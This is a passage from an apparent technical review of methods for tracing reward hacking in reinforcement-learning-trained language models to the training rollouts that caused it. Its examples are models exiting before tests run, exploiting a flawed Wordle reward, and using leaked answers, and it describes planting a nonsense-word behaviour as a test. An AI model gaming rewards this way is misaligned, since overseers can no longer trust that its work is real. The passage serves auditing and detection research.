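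However, W is defined for an entire training run, so a log of 800,000 rollouts from one run gives only one value of W. Weighting rollouts individually answers a narrower question, such as how a given altered model would behave on the logged prompts. An auditor who has that model could usually just sample from it, so weighting individual rollouts is mainly useful when the environment is slow or expensive to run.

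### How fast the useful sample shrinks

The logarithm of a weight is a sum of many small terms, one per token, so it is reasonable to treat it as roughly normal. Call its variance v. Weights average 1 over the logged policy's rollouts, which forces the mean of the log-weight to be −v/2. The average of the squared weight is then exp(v), and the effective share of the sample is

(average weight)² / (average squared weight) = exp(−v)

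For example, a per-token variance of 0.001 gives a standard deviation of 0.032, so the two models typically differ by about 3 percent in the probability they give a token. If the terms are uncorrelated, their variances add, and a rollout of 10,000 tokens has v = 10. The effective share is then exp(−10), or about one useful rollout in 22,000. Half of all rollouts would have weights below 0.007, and a few very large weights would bring the average up to 1.

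The following numbers are illustrative and keep the per-token variance at 0.001.

| Tokens in the rollout | v | Effective share, exp(−v) | Sample size by the divergence criterion, exp(v/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 37 percent | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 148 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 3 × 10⁴³ | 5 × 10²¹ |

The last column comes from *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015), which argues that variance makes the problem look worse than it is. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, a sample size of about exp(D) is necessary and sufficient. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-weight over rollouts from the new policy, which is v/2 in the normal case. The threshold is approximate, with a margin on the order of one standard deviation of the log-weight, which at v = 10 is a factor of about 24 in either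 direction.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives the two criteria for different classes of functions, so which one applies depends on what one is estimating. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) adds that the gap between them has no upper limit. It also uses the theorem to show that, beyond the threshold, part of the error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that part takes sixteen times as much data. Under either criterion, the required sample size grows exponentially with length, and the choice between them only changes the length at which the method stops working.

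The sum has far more terms when it covers all the later rounds of training. With 8,192 rollouts per round, 1,000 tokens per rollout and 100 rounds left, there are 819 million tokens, so a per-token variance of 0.001 would make v about 819,000. That is too pessimistic, because leaving out one rollout in 8,192 should change the next model by much less than 3 percent per token. But v would stay at 10 only if the typical difference were about 0.011 percent per token in every round. If the difference instead grew by 5 percent per round, it would have to start at around 0.0003 percent for v to stay at 10. These figures are again illustrative, since the real ones depend on the learning rate and on how unstable training is. Even v = 10 requires roughly a hundred logged runs, and the auditor typically has only one.

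### Rollouts the log does not contain

Coverage is a separate problem from high variance, which more data can reduce. Suppose that late in training 9,999 of every 10,000 rollouts exit before the tests run, and that the altered model would do so in only 10 percent of rollouts. A round of 8,192 logged rollouts then has a 44 percent chance of containing no honest attempt.

If the two models differ only in how often they hack, every logged hack gets a weight of about 0.1. The other 90 percent of the altered model's behaviour does not appear in the log. Plain importance sampling still gets the hacking rate right, at 10 percent, because the log covers hacks. But it can't estimate how the altered model would have tackled the problems, which attempts would have passed, or what the resulting updates would have taught it, and the rest of the alternative run depends on all three.

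The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem here, because all the weights in the log are equal and it therefore takes its maximum value of 8,192. A better check is the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.1. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct a similar example from N equally likely outcomes. The new policy puts just over half its probability on one outcome and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Until that one outcome appears in the sample, every weight is one half, so the effective sample size is again at its maximum.

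Collecting more of the same data helps very slowly, since getting 100 honest attempts would take about a million rollouts. The auditor could instead use rollouts from the early rounds, when the model still worked honestly. Jiang and Li note that their analysis extends easily to data from several logged policies. This would address the missing coverage, but v would be very large because the weights would compare a late model with one from many training rounds earlier.

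### Remedies and their prices

The crudest remedy is to clip the weights, replacing any weight above a limit with the limit. With v = 10 and a limit of 10, the average squared weight drops from 22,000 to 1.7. But clipping also removes 70 percent of the total weight, so the estimate of a quantity that is always 1 would be 0.3. The lost weight comes from the rollouts that the altered model favours most strongly over the original, which are the ones that would show how the alternative run differs.

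Self-normalising means dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which keeps the estimate within the range of the logged outcomes. Jiang and Li describe it as having lower variance and as biased but consistent, meaning that the bias vanishes as the sample grows. The drawback is clearest when there is only one logged run. The weight W then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, leaving F(θ(0, c*)), the result of training the altered model on the logged data. This is the same as replay, so an auditor who self-normalises a single run gains nothing from computing W. In the coverage example, self-normalising would also turn a correct hacking rate of 10 percent into an estimate of 100 percent.

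Another approach, per-step importance sampling, multiplies fewer ratios. It weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point, since later actions can't have affected it. This helps when rewards arrive during the rollout. If the grader scores only the finished rollout, the only reward comes after the last token, so its weight is still the product of all the ratios.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) avoids the long product by comparing how often the two policies visit each state. The method suits problems where the same states keep recurring. A language model's state is all the text so far, so the ratio of two models' chances of reaching a state is the same product of token ratios. An auditor would first need a coarser description of the state, perhaps the contents of the code repository regardless of how the model produced them, and would have to assume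 that it left out nothing important.

Doubly robust estimation combines importance sampling with prediction. For a single action a in situation s with reward r and ratio ρ, the estimate is

V̂(s) + ρ · (r − Q̂(s, a))

Here Q̂ is the predicted reward for that action and V̂ is the prediction averaged over the new policy's actions. The ratio multiplies only the prediction error, so there is little error to amplify when the predictions are good. For longer episodes, Jiang and Li apply the formula one step at a time, starting from the last step. They tested it using 5,000 logged episodes of 100 steps from Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With the best split of the data between prediction and correction, the estimator was more accurate than per-step importance sampling, with or without self-normalisation. It was usually more accurate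 even when a constant guess replaced the predictions.

The estimate stays unbiased if the predictor is trained on separate data. For a whole training run, the predictor would have to forecast the final hacking rate from an intermediate checkpoint, and training it to do that would presumably take many completed runs.

Jiang and Li also prove a limit on all such methods. When the state is the whole history, the reward comes at the end and the estimator assumes nothing more about the environment, any unbiased estimator has a variance of at least

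sum over steps t of the average of ρ²₁:ₜ₋₁ · Var(V(sₜ) | everything before)

where ρ₁:ₜ₋₁ is the product of the ratios so far and V(sₜ) is the expected final reward from the new state. This describes a language model's situation well, but the second factor matters. It measures how unpredictable the environment's responses are, and the model's own choices don't contribute to it. In a single-turn coding problem with fixed tests, nothing random happens outside the model after the prompt, so the later terms are zero and a perfect predictor would remove the problem. An agent that browses live websites or negotiates with a simulated customer gets random responses throughout, and the squared product remains however good the predictor is.

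The auditor can also shorten the horizon. In Rege's truncated version, the altered model influences the data for only L rounds, so only those rounds contribute ratios. If each round adds 0.2 to v, the effective share is 37 percent after five rounds and one part in 22,000 after fifty. The truncated estimate leaves out the future-data effect of the omitted rounds.

The last remedy changes the question from removing the rollout to reducing its weight very slightly. Near the original run all the ratios are close to 1, and the derivative of their product is a sum:

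dW/dw = sum over later tokens of d log π / dw

The variance of a sum of uncorrelated terms grows in proportion to the number of terms, while the variance of the product grows exponentially. If the log-ratio scales with the change in weight and v would be 10 for full removal, the sum has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so estimating the future-data term of a hacking rate with a standard error of 0.1 would take at most about 1,000 logged runs. By the variance formula, using the weights for full removal could require 2.2 million runs.

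The derivative can poorly predict the effect of removing a rollout, though. Suppose the final hacking rate is σ(6w − 1), where w is the rollout's weight and σ is the logistic function that Rege's two-round example uses. At w = 1, the rate is 99.3 percent and the derivative is 0.04, which suggests that removing the rollout would lower the rate by 4 percentage points. Removing it (w = 0) would in fact lower the rate by 72 points, to 27 percent. When a model already hacks almost every time, a small change in any one rollout's weight hardly changes the rate, so the derivative is least informative about the models that hack most.

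### Which records an estimate depends on

A few heavily weighted records can determine an off-policy estimate, and it is possible to find out which. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, define a record's influence as the change in the estimate when one deletes the record. For ordinary importance sampling with N trajectories, the influence of trajectory j is

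(estimate − wⱼgⱼ) / (N − 1)

so one very large weight shows up immediately. Most of their work uses a different estimator, which predicts long-term reward by averaging over similar logged situations. Its basic records are transitions, each consisting of a situation, an action and what followed.

The researchers tried the method on records of 346 intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Of 6,863 transitions, six changed the estimated value of a treatment policy by more than 5 percent. One, which changed it by 29 percent, showed a sudden, untreated drop in blood pressure in an otherwise stable patient. An intensive-care doctor judged the drop to be a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. Another flagged transition came from a wrong timestamp. After the researchers corrected the two records, neither transition was still influential.

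The method can also expose missing coverage. If an influential transition leads to a situation where nobody in the data took the action the new policy would take, the data don't record what would follow, and Gottesman and colleagues declare the policy impossible to evaluate. In a cancer-treatment simulator, this rule flagged a dataset whose estimate was off by 38 percent. In the same simulator, three kinds of importance sampling gave three different lists of most influential trajectories from one dataset, so influence in this sense depends on the estimator as well as the data.

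None of this identifies what taught a policy its behavior, because the policy under evaluation stays fixed while the records change. For example, if an auditor estimates that an altered run would have hacked 10 percent of the time, Gottesman and colleagues' method can show that the estimate depends on three unusual rollouts, but those rollouts may have played no part in teaching the policy to hack.

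### Stored trajectories in place of new ones

Zhu and colleagues use off-policy influence to choose training problems for language models. They score a prompt by how closely its policy gradient aligns with the average gradient on a set of validation problems. Computing those gradients properly would require sampling new solutions to every prompt from the current model, so they instead use solutions that the base model generated before training.

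The exact correction for that substitution is the product of the token ratios over the whole solution. The researchers reject it because of its variance and weight each token by its own ratio alone. This ignores the difference in how likely the two models are to reach that point in the text, so the estimate is biased unless the models are close. The researchers argue that the models are close because a penalty during training usually keeps the estimated divergence from the base model below 0.1. If that figure is an average per token, as is usual in GRPO, it allows large differences over a whole solution. Even 0.01 per token adds up to 20 over 2,000 tokens, and by Chatterjee and Diaconis's criterion, using the full product would then require roughly 500 million samples.

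The method worked for choosing data. Every 200 steps, Zhu and colleagues rescored the training problems and kept the top 10 percent. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 2.66 times fewer steps than with the full dataset, and training was still about 2.2 times faster after counting selection time. After 1,000 steps, accuracy on the targeted mathematics tests was 70.3 percent, compared with 69.4 percent for the full dataset and 68.0 percent for a random 10 percent redrawn at each stage. The advantage over random selection suggests that the scores contain information about which problems help.

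Stored-data gradients are much less convincing as a way of tracing a cause. The researchers compared them with freshly sampled gradients on 50 problems. The cosine similarity was above 0.6 for 40 of the problems, so the directions broadly agreed. For each problem, they then listed the 10 percent of problems with the most similar gradients, and only 28.8 percent of the stored-data lists matched the fresh ones. That much mismatch is acceptable when selecting problems, because many different sets would do, but not when an auditor wants to name the few episodes behind a hack.

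The scores also apply to prompts, not individual rollouts. They cover only the next stretch of training and do not estimate how removing a prompt would change the data collected later. The experiments covered only single-turn mathematics, and Zhu and colleagues did not analyse the estimator's bias or variance. Prompts on which the base model always failed or always succeeded have no stored gradient, because all their advantages are zero. This is a serious gap for tracing hacks. If the base model never produced a particular cheat, the stored solutions contain no example of it, and the prompt where the model later discovered it may have no score.

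### Whether a collapse can serve as an alarm

If hacking moves a model far from its earlier behaviour, the failure of the weights may itself be a sign of hacking. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* tests this idea with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model playing Wordle, the word-guessing game. The model could choose from only 156 words, few enough to compute every ratio exactly. The flawed reward gave more credit for a correct letter in the wrong place than for one in the right place. A policy counted as hacking if it raised this reward while its true score, which rewards solving quickly, went down.

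The author tried seven times to train a hacker with GRPO and failed each time, even after removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The author then made hackers by fine-tuning on the moves of a scripted program that exploited the reward. The log contained 2,000 games by a model that played honestly, with 15 percent of moves chosen at random to improve coverage. The author decided in advance to treat an effective share below 0.05 as unreliable. The last column of the table gives the share of a policy's moves that the honest player would almost never have made.

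| Policy | Effective share | Estimated flawed reward | Actual flawed reward | Moves alien to the honest player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, slightly different training | 0.64 | 0.397–0.413 | 0.385–0.401 | 0.05 |
| Trained on the flawed reward, did not hack | 0.48 | 0.396 | 0.382 | 0.02 |
| Worse on both scores | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 | 0.12 |
| Better on both scores | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.01 |
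| Higher flawed reward, true score unchanged | 0.00 | 0.504 | 0.563 | 0.12 |
| Mild hacker | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.443 | 0.16 |
| Hacker that solves more games, but slowly | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.524 | 0.15 |
| Severe hacker | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.15 |

Coverage collapsed for all three confirmed hackers, each of which had an effective sample of fewer than 10 games out of 2,000. It also collapsed for a policy that the author first certified as a hacker, but the author retracted that finding after two repetitions with a less noisy test showed almost no change in the true score. A genuinely better player also fell below the threshold, while a worse one passed. The collapse therefore measured how far a policy was from the honest player. It did not reliably indicate a wrong estimate either, since the estimate for the severe hacker was correct to three decimal places.

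The author then compared the slow-solving hacker with an honest policy whose weights had nearly the same variance. The effective sample size separated the two perfectly across 20 subsets of the log. But to count as specific to hacking, a measure also had to track the gap between flawed and true reward clearly more closely than it tracked distance, and none of the six did. This test was weak because the estimates of the gap used the same collapsed weights.

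The share of alien moves looks more promising, since no honest policy exceeded 0.05 and no hacker fell below 0.15. But the Wordle study used one random seed and one flawed reward, its games lasted at most six turns, and all the hackers learned from scripted teachers. The measure would probably miss a hack made of ordinary-looking moves, and the study didn't test one. The author offers the pattern as a way to decide which models to test first.

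A bigger obstacle for tracing is that the comparison runs in the opposite direction from the one an auditor needs. The log came from an honest player and the new policies were the hackers, whereas an auditor has the log of a run that learned to hack and wants to know about one that might not have. In that situation, the log may contain no honest attempts and the effective sample size may still look perfect. For a single training run it always looks perfect, because there is only one weight and so no variation among weights.

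Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a related result about the estimated variance, a common test of whether importance sampling has converged. However far apart the two policies are, the test will very probably have passed by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance. That sample size is astronomically large in the proof, but the failure also occurs in practice. In an example with 100 coin flips, where the logged policy uses a fair coin and the new policy uses one that lands heads 70 percent of the time, the test stayed misleading up to a million samples. They suggest instead checking the largest weight's expected share of the total, which should be small. For a single run that share is 1, which correctly signals that the estimate is worthless. This check still misses some failures, including their N-outcome trap.

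An auditor who has both models can avoid relying on importance weights. At each logged token, the auditor computes the KL divergence of the original model's next-token distribution from the altered model's, then sums these values over all later rounds. Averaged over runs of the original training, this sum equals the divergence D between the two distributions of later data, in the direction that needs no samples from the altered run. By Pinsker's inequality, recollection and expected replay differ by at most √(D/2) for any outcome between 0 and 1. If D is 0.005, letting the altered model collect its own data would move the final hacking rate at most 5 percentage points from the expected replay result. If D is 5, the limit exceeds 100 percentage points and is uninformative. One log gives only one draw of the sum, so a small value is encouraging but not conclusive. If the value is large, the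 auditor probably has to run the altered training to learn its outcome.

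## Scoring rollouts by their gradients, and checking by retraining

An auditor who can't rerun training for every suspect rollout can try to use gradients to predict what retraining would show. TracIn does this for a fixed dataset by comparing a training example's gradient with the gradient of the behaviour the auditor wants to explain. Researchers have since adapted the method to reinforcement learning, first within one round of data collection and then across several. They have also begun to check the predictions by retraining.

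### One round at a time

Hu and colleagues avoid the circular dependence between model and data by looking at a single round of PPO. The current policy fills a buffer with records, and the algorithm then takes many gradient steps on that buffer before collecting new records. The data stay fixed during those steps, so TracIn applies. In a game or robot simulation, a record is one action in one situation, together with its reward and advantage. For a language model, it is a prompt and a whole response.

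The score needs a target function f that measures the behaviour of interest. To explain why the policy takes action a in situation s, Hu and colleagues use

f_action(θ) = log π(a | s; θ)

To explain performance, one would ideally use the expected total reward. But returns from individual episodes are noisy, and there is no fixed test set because the data depend on the policy. They substitute

f_return(θ) = average over reference records of Â(s, a) · log π(a | s; θ)

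where Â is the estimated advantage. The reference records come from the policy at the start of the round, so the training buffer doubles as the test set. The score of record z is then

score(z) = Σⱼ ∇f(θⱼ) · ∇L(θⱼ, z)

The sum runs over the round's gradient steps that used z, and L is the PPO objective for that record. A positive score means the updates on z pushed the policy towards the target. The product also grows with the size of the gradients, and tests with a planted behaviour can expose this confound.

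Whether the method can work for hacking depends on the choice of target. The advantages in f_return come from the grader's rewards, so if the grader passes programs that exit early, those rollouts have high advantages and will tend to score as helpful. An auditor would need f_action with a sample hack as the action, or a return target based on a grader that rejects the hack.

Hu and colleagues tested the scores in six small environments, ranging from grid worlds to simulated driving. In FrozenLake, a grid world where the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes, many of the most harmful records had advantages of the wrong sign, so training rewarded bad moves and punished good ones. In the driving simulator, the researchers tracked how the agent learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the top records were those in which the agent slowed down and got a positive advantage,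 or did something else and got a negative one, regardless of traffic. Later, records from similar traffic situations dominated. Once the agent had almost fully learned the habit, the scores fell close to zero and were mostly noise. If hacks develop in the same way, an auditor who scores only the last rounds will find very little, and should use checkpoints from when the hack was still spreading.

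The researchers also removed the records with negative scores from single rounds and retrained from the checkpoint at the start of each round. This usually improved the policy, whereas removing random records usually made it worse. However, in one driving simulator round where ordinary training made no progress, filtering reduced the return, presumably because the reference records were as misleading as the training records. When applied in every round, the filter matched ordinary training's performance in 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation. A score describes how a record pushed the policy during one round, which may differ from the effect that leaving it out would have had on the final model.

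### Filtering a language model's rollouts

Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, compare rollouts with a validation set of worked solutions that people prefer, a reference that doesn't depend on the grader. Before each policy update, their method, Influence-Guided PPO, computes the gradient that would make those solutions more likely. It scores each rollout by the dot product of this gradient and the rollout's own PPO gradient, then discards rollouts with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores.

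The researchers tested this on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using problems in mathematics, physics and everyday social reasoning. The method significantly outperformed the alternatives in 36 of 45 comparisons. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 68.3 percent correctly with the method and 55.7 percent with ordinary PPO. Discarding a random half of the rollouts worked less well than using the scores to choose, so the scores contained useful information.

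They also looked at which rollouts the filter removed. GPT-4o sorted the mathematics rollouts with correct answers by the quality of their reasoning, and its labels matched human judgement in 93 of 100 checked cases. Some rollouts took a shortcut, skipping essential steps on the way to a correct answer, which is milder than most reward hacks. Depending on the model, 23 to 30 percent of the negative-scoring rollouts did this, compared with 11 to 19 percent of the positive-scoring ones. The filter made shortcuts rarer but left many in the training data. It also discarded many sound rollouts, since GPT-4o found no flaw in 59 to 75 percent of the negative-scoring ones with correct answers. That is reasonable for a filter, but a negative score is only weak evidence that any particular rollout is flawed.

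Shu and colleagues consider leave-one-out retraining computationally impossible at this scale, and they judge the scores by how filtering affects accuracy. They chose PPO over GRPO because GRPO makes the advantages in a group depend on one another. In the earlier four-rollout example, a gradient score would miss the hack's effect on the honest attempts.

### Following a record into later rounds

Liu and colleagues begin with an explicit counterfactual. Let z be one use of one record in one minibatch. Remove it, continue training, and let the altered policy collect its own data in later rounds. The leave-one-out quantity is

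RL-LOO(z; f) = f(θ_T without z) − f(θ_T)

where θ_T are the final parameters. In Rege's terms this is a recollection effect. PPO usually passes over each buffer several times, so removing one use of a record is a smaller change than removing the record. For f, the researchers take the negative of the return target, calculated on records from the final policy. A negative value therefore means that the final policy would have been better without z.

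Their estimator, RL-IF, avoids retraining by asking what would happen if z had slightly less weight. Let Δ be the rate at which the parameters change as that weight falls. At the step that used z,

Δ = (η / b) ∇ℓ(θ, z)

where η is the learning rate, b is the minibatch size and ℓ is the PPO loss. Every later update transforms this difference:

Δ_new = (I − (η / b) H) Δ_old + B Δ_start

The first term is the optimisation effect. Slightly different parameters have slightly different gradients on the same data, and H, the sum of the minibatch's second-derivative matrices, measures by how much. The other term is the sampling effect, which depends on Δ_start, the difference at the start of the round, when the policy collected its data:

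B = −(η / b) Σₓ ∇ℓ(θ, x) ∇log P(x)ᵀ

Here P(x) is the probability of collecting record x. Multiplying ∇log P(x)ᵀ by Δ_start gives the rate at which x becomes more likely, and B scales x's ordinary update by that rate. This is the same first-order correction as the derivative of the importance weight in the previous section. It is zero for the rest of the round that contains z, because those data already exist. The final score is

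RL-IF(z; f) = ∇f(θ_T) · Δ_T

Tracking Δ separately for each record would be far too slow. Liu and colleagues instead score every record in one pass by starting from ∇f(θ_T) and carrying it backwards through the updates. The pass requires the parameters and minibatch at each update, which an auditor must have saved or be able to reconstruct.

Setting B to zero gives a cheaper version, RL-IF-opt, which keeps later data as logged and so estimates a replay effect. Liu and colleagues justify the shortcut with a bound. Let Aₜ be the matrix that carries Δ through round t by optimisation alone, and let Cₜ be the matrix that also includes sampling. If N rounds follow the one that contains z, the products of these matrices over those rounds satisfy

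‖product of Cₜ − product of Aₜ‖ ≤ (e^α N^α − 1) · product of ‖Aₜ‖

α = G √L · η₀ / (1 − η₀Λ)²

G bounds the size of the gradients, Λ the curvature of the loss, and L how sharply the data change with the parameters, while η₀ sets the scale of the learning rate. For small α, the factor in front is about α(1 + log N), which grows slowly with N. With α = 0.05, the factor is 9 percent after two rounds and 32 percent after a hundred.

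The slow growth depends on the unusual assumption that the learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of rounds since z. No single schedule can satisfy this for records from different rounds. The paper also proves a more general bound in which each round's relative gap compounds. If the gap is 5 percent in every round, as it might be with a constant learning rate, the factor is about 10 percent after two rounds but about 13,000 percent after a hundred. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about long runs at a constant rate.

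### Comparing the scores with retraining

Removing one record usually changes the final policy too little to measure against the randomness of training, so the main test was to remove many at once. Liu and colleagues used two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, and trained each for two rounds. They drew 100 random subsets of 4,096 records each, as many as one full round collects. They retrained 32 times without each subset, letting the altered policy gather its own later data, and averaged the change in the target. They then compared each average change with the sum of the removed records' scores.

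A smaller test in FrozenLake used 256 retraining runs to compare scores with the effects of single removals. The table shows rank correlations for the robot results and ordinary correlations for FrozenLake, with their standard errors.

| Method | Ant, subsets | HalfCheetah, subsets | FrozenLake, single removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 ± 0.06 | −0.06 ± 0.03 | not reported |
| TracIn | 0.06 ± 0.10 | 0.14 ± 0.04 | 0.54 ± 0.17 |
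| RL-IF-opt | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 0.46 ± 0.16 |
| RL-IF with sampling | 0.19 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.04 |

On the robots, RL-IF was clearly better than chance, but TracIn on Ant was not. Still, a correlation of about 0.2 accounts for only 4 or 5 percent of the variation in ranks. Some of the shortfall may come from noise in the retraining results, which remains even after 32 repeats. In a separate test with fixed later data, RL-IF tracked the true effects well, and its accuracy declined slowly over one to five rounds, while TracIn did well for one round and then failed.

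### Whether later data can be ignored

On Ant and HalfCheetah, including the sampling effect changed the correlation by at most 0.001. Rege proved that the change in future data can reverse the direction of a rollout's effect. These results are compatible because the bound limits only the difference between two matrices. A record's score also depends on the directions of its gradient and the target's. If the optimisation part of a score is close to zero, as it was in Rege's bandit, a small correction can change the score's sign.

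The bandit also took very large steps, whereas the robots had a learning rate of 0.0001 and a penalty for moving away from the policy that collected the data. Since training lasted only two rounds, removing a record could affect at most one later round of data collection, so any sampling effect could not compound from round to round.

The estimator also leaves out part of the sampling effect. In practice, Liu and colleagues replace ∇log P(x) with ∇log π(a | s), which accounts for the altered policy choosing different actions in a given situation but not for its reaching different situations. The retraining runs included both effects. The near-identical scores on the robots therefore show only that the modelled part adds little, and with correlations of 0.2, the effect of the omitted part could still be substantial.

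In FrozenLake, the sampling term raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.69. The standard errors are large, so this is suggestive at best, but a larger relative sampling effect could plausibly explain the increase. Liu and colleagues' rough indicator of that effect's relative size, η√L/Λ, was about 18,000 times as large in FrozenLake as in Ant. FrozenLake's learning rate was 50 times higher and its loss far less curved. Its listed settings also include no penalty for moving away from the earlier policy, and the agent gets a reward only when it reaches the goal.

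Sampling may also matter for hacking onset, the first training step at which at least half of sampled rollouts are hacks. This calculation is inferred from the GRPO formula and is not an experimental result. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a hack with reward 1 and an honest attempt with reward 0, and the model hacks with probability p. With many rollouts per group, each update raises the log-odds of hacking in proportion to √(p(1 − p)). The increase is small when hacks are rare and largest at p = 0.5.

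Suppose that one early rollout raised the log-odds by a small amount δ when p was 1 percent. If the model gathers its own data, this difference grows at first, because a model that hacks more often gets larger updates towards hacking. With small steps, the difference reaches about 5δ when p is 50 percent, then shrinks back to δ by the time p is 99 percent. If later data stay fixed, the plain policy gradient keeps the difference at δ throughout. In this toy model, the sampling effect therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the rollout's influence at onset, when p is 50 percent, and almost none of it when p is 99 percent.

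Replay with PPO would capture some of this growth. PPO's probability ratio falls below 1 for logged hacks that the altered model is less likely to write, so those hacks count for less. This may partly explain why RL-IF-opt loses so little on the robots. But the ratio covers only the choice of each token given the text before it, so it wouldn't fully correct for an agent that reaches different situations. The robot results therefore don't justify ignoring later data in a run where hacking increased sharply.

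### Errors from Adam and from long runs

Gradient scores can be wrong even when the later data are fixed. Deng and colleagues separate three sources of error in supervised learning: a formula that doesn't match the training procedure, approximations within the formula, and hardware effects such as rounding. Hardware effects were small in their tests. The most damaging mismatch was treating AdamW as plain gradient descent.

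Removing an example changes both the gradient and the factor by which AdamW rescales each step, and the optimiser's running averages carry both changes into later steps. RL-IF is derived for plain gradient descent, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, but the listed settings for Ant and HalfCheetah use Adam, while FrozenLake used plain gradient descent. This mismatch may explain part of the low correlations on Ant and HalfCheetah, although the FrozenLake test differed in other ways too.

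After the scores were corrected for the optimiser, most of the remaining error came from assuming that small changes have proportional effects. This error accumulates with each update after the example, and it grows with the learning rate. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, the corrected scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the true effects at a learning rate of 0.00001, but only 0.21 at 0.001. When a batch was used shortly before the end of training, the scores ranked its examples almost perfectly at every learning rate tested.

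Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. Across four tests with small image classifiers, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual errors was between 0.83 and 0.89. An auditor could use a similar formula to decide which scores to trust, but the researchers tested theirs only on supervised learning and left reinforcement learning for future work.

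These results favour scoring rollouts against a checkpoint soon after hacking onset rather than the final model. This shortens the period over which errors build up and, according to Hu and colleagues, also avoids the late phase when scores are mostly noise. But a short window excludes earlier rollouts that may have made the hack common enough to spread.

### From better training to a named cause

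Liu and colleagues built a filter called RINSE that uses the optimisation-only scores. It trains normally for up to five rounds, scores all the records, and removes those with the most harmful scores, usually the worst 10 percent. It then returns to the starting checkpoint and trains again on the rest. Across six control tasks, RINSE needed 42.8 percent fewer rollouts on average to match ordinary PPO. On Ant and FrozenLake, though, the extra computation took more time than the reduction in rollouts saved.

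They also trained GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open language model, to write less toxic text. RINSE reached the same reduction in toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as Hu and colleagues' filter. A separate classifier scored the results, which guards against gains that come from exploiting the training reward. At equal toxicity, the text was no less fluent or varied.

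A filter can work well even if its scores are mostly wrong about individual records, so its success doesn't show that the scores identify the rollouts responsible for a behaviour. Suppose that scores and true effects are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.2, roughly the figure for the robots. Removing the worst-scoring tenth would then remove records whose true effects are on average 0.35 standard deviations worse than the mean, which adds up over thousands of records. Yet only about 17 percent of the removed records would belong to the truly worst tenth, compared with 10 percent under random removal, so an auditor who named them as the worst culprits would usually be wrong.

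Filtering may also help for reasons that have little to do with hacking. Many of the harmful records in FrozenLake had wrong advantage estimates, and Hu and colleagues found that removing records with badly wrong estimates worked about as well there as their gradient filter. This simpler method failed in a larger grid world. Part of the benefit therefore comes from removing errors in PPO's advantage estimates. A hack, by contrast, spreads because the grader is wrong, and a return target based on that grader is wrong too. RINSE's second pass also reuses logged data, so its success doesn't show that the scores predict what happens when the altered policy collects new data.

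A more convincing test would remove the highest-scoring hacks, let the model collect new data, and compare its hacking rate with that of a run that removes the same number of other hacks. Removing random rollouts instead would be too easy a comparison, because a score that only detected hacks could beat it.

### Gradients that recognise hacks

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* that gradients can be good for recognising hacks. Their method, GRIFT, computes the gradient that would make a response more probable, using small sets of parameters added to five layers of the model. It compresses the gradient into a short vector and scales the vector to length 1. A clustering algorithm then divides the responses into two groups, and a reviewer (a language model in the experiments) labels each group after looking at 16 typical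 examples.

The researchers tested GRIFT on hacks that tend not to show in the model's written reasoning. In the mathematics task, the prompt leaked the correct answer disguised as a problem number. They labelled a response as a hack if the model succeeded when this number was correct but failed when it was wrong. On a similar coding task, GRIFT's F1 score, which penalises both missed hacks and false alarms, was around 80 percent, compared with about 10 percent for a language model that read the reasoning. On mathematics, GRIFT detected hacks from the earliest checkpoints tested. It became less accurate once more than 90 percent of responses were hacks, because its clustering tends to produce groups of similar size.

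Filtering with these fingerprints also improved training. Wang and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from before hacking dominated, sampled correct answers, and fine-tuned it on those that GRIFT classified as honest. The model's true accuracy in mathematics was 37.1 percent, versus 32.0 percent after fine-tuning on a random selection. Continued reinforcement learning with the leaked answers reduced accuracy to 5.7 percent, while training without leaks gave 48.4 percent.

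A fingerprint still can't show which rollouts taught the hack, because it leaves out the advantage. Like a monitor's flags, it doesn't distinguish hacks that training encouraged from those it discouraged or ignored. Restoring the advantage and the gradient's length would bring the method close to TracIn, and the resulting scores would need the same checks by retraining.

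## Tests with a planted behaviour whose cause is known

Retraining can show whether a gradient score was right, but Liu and colleagues needed hundreds of runs even for a tiny grid world. A researcher can instead plant a behaviour by rewarding something odd in known rollouts, then see whether an attribution method finds those rollouts. Nautiyal (2026) did this for GRPO in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* and released the tools as BehaviorTrace.

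### A reward for a nonsense word

Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". A model would almost never write QZXBT by chance, so reinforcement learning would have had nothing to reward. Training therefore began with a supervised warm-up of 200 steps on ten examples of the pairing, followed by 1,000 steps of GRPO, each with four groups of four rollouts. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for an 8-point bonus, which they received if they contained QZXBT. This bonus works like a scoring error that rewards something irrelevant.

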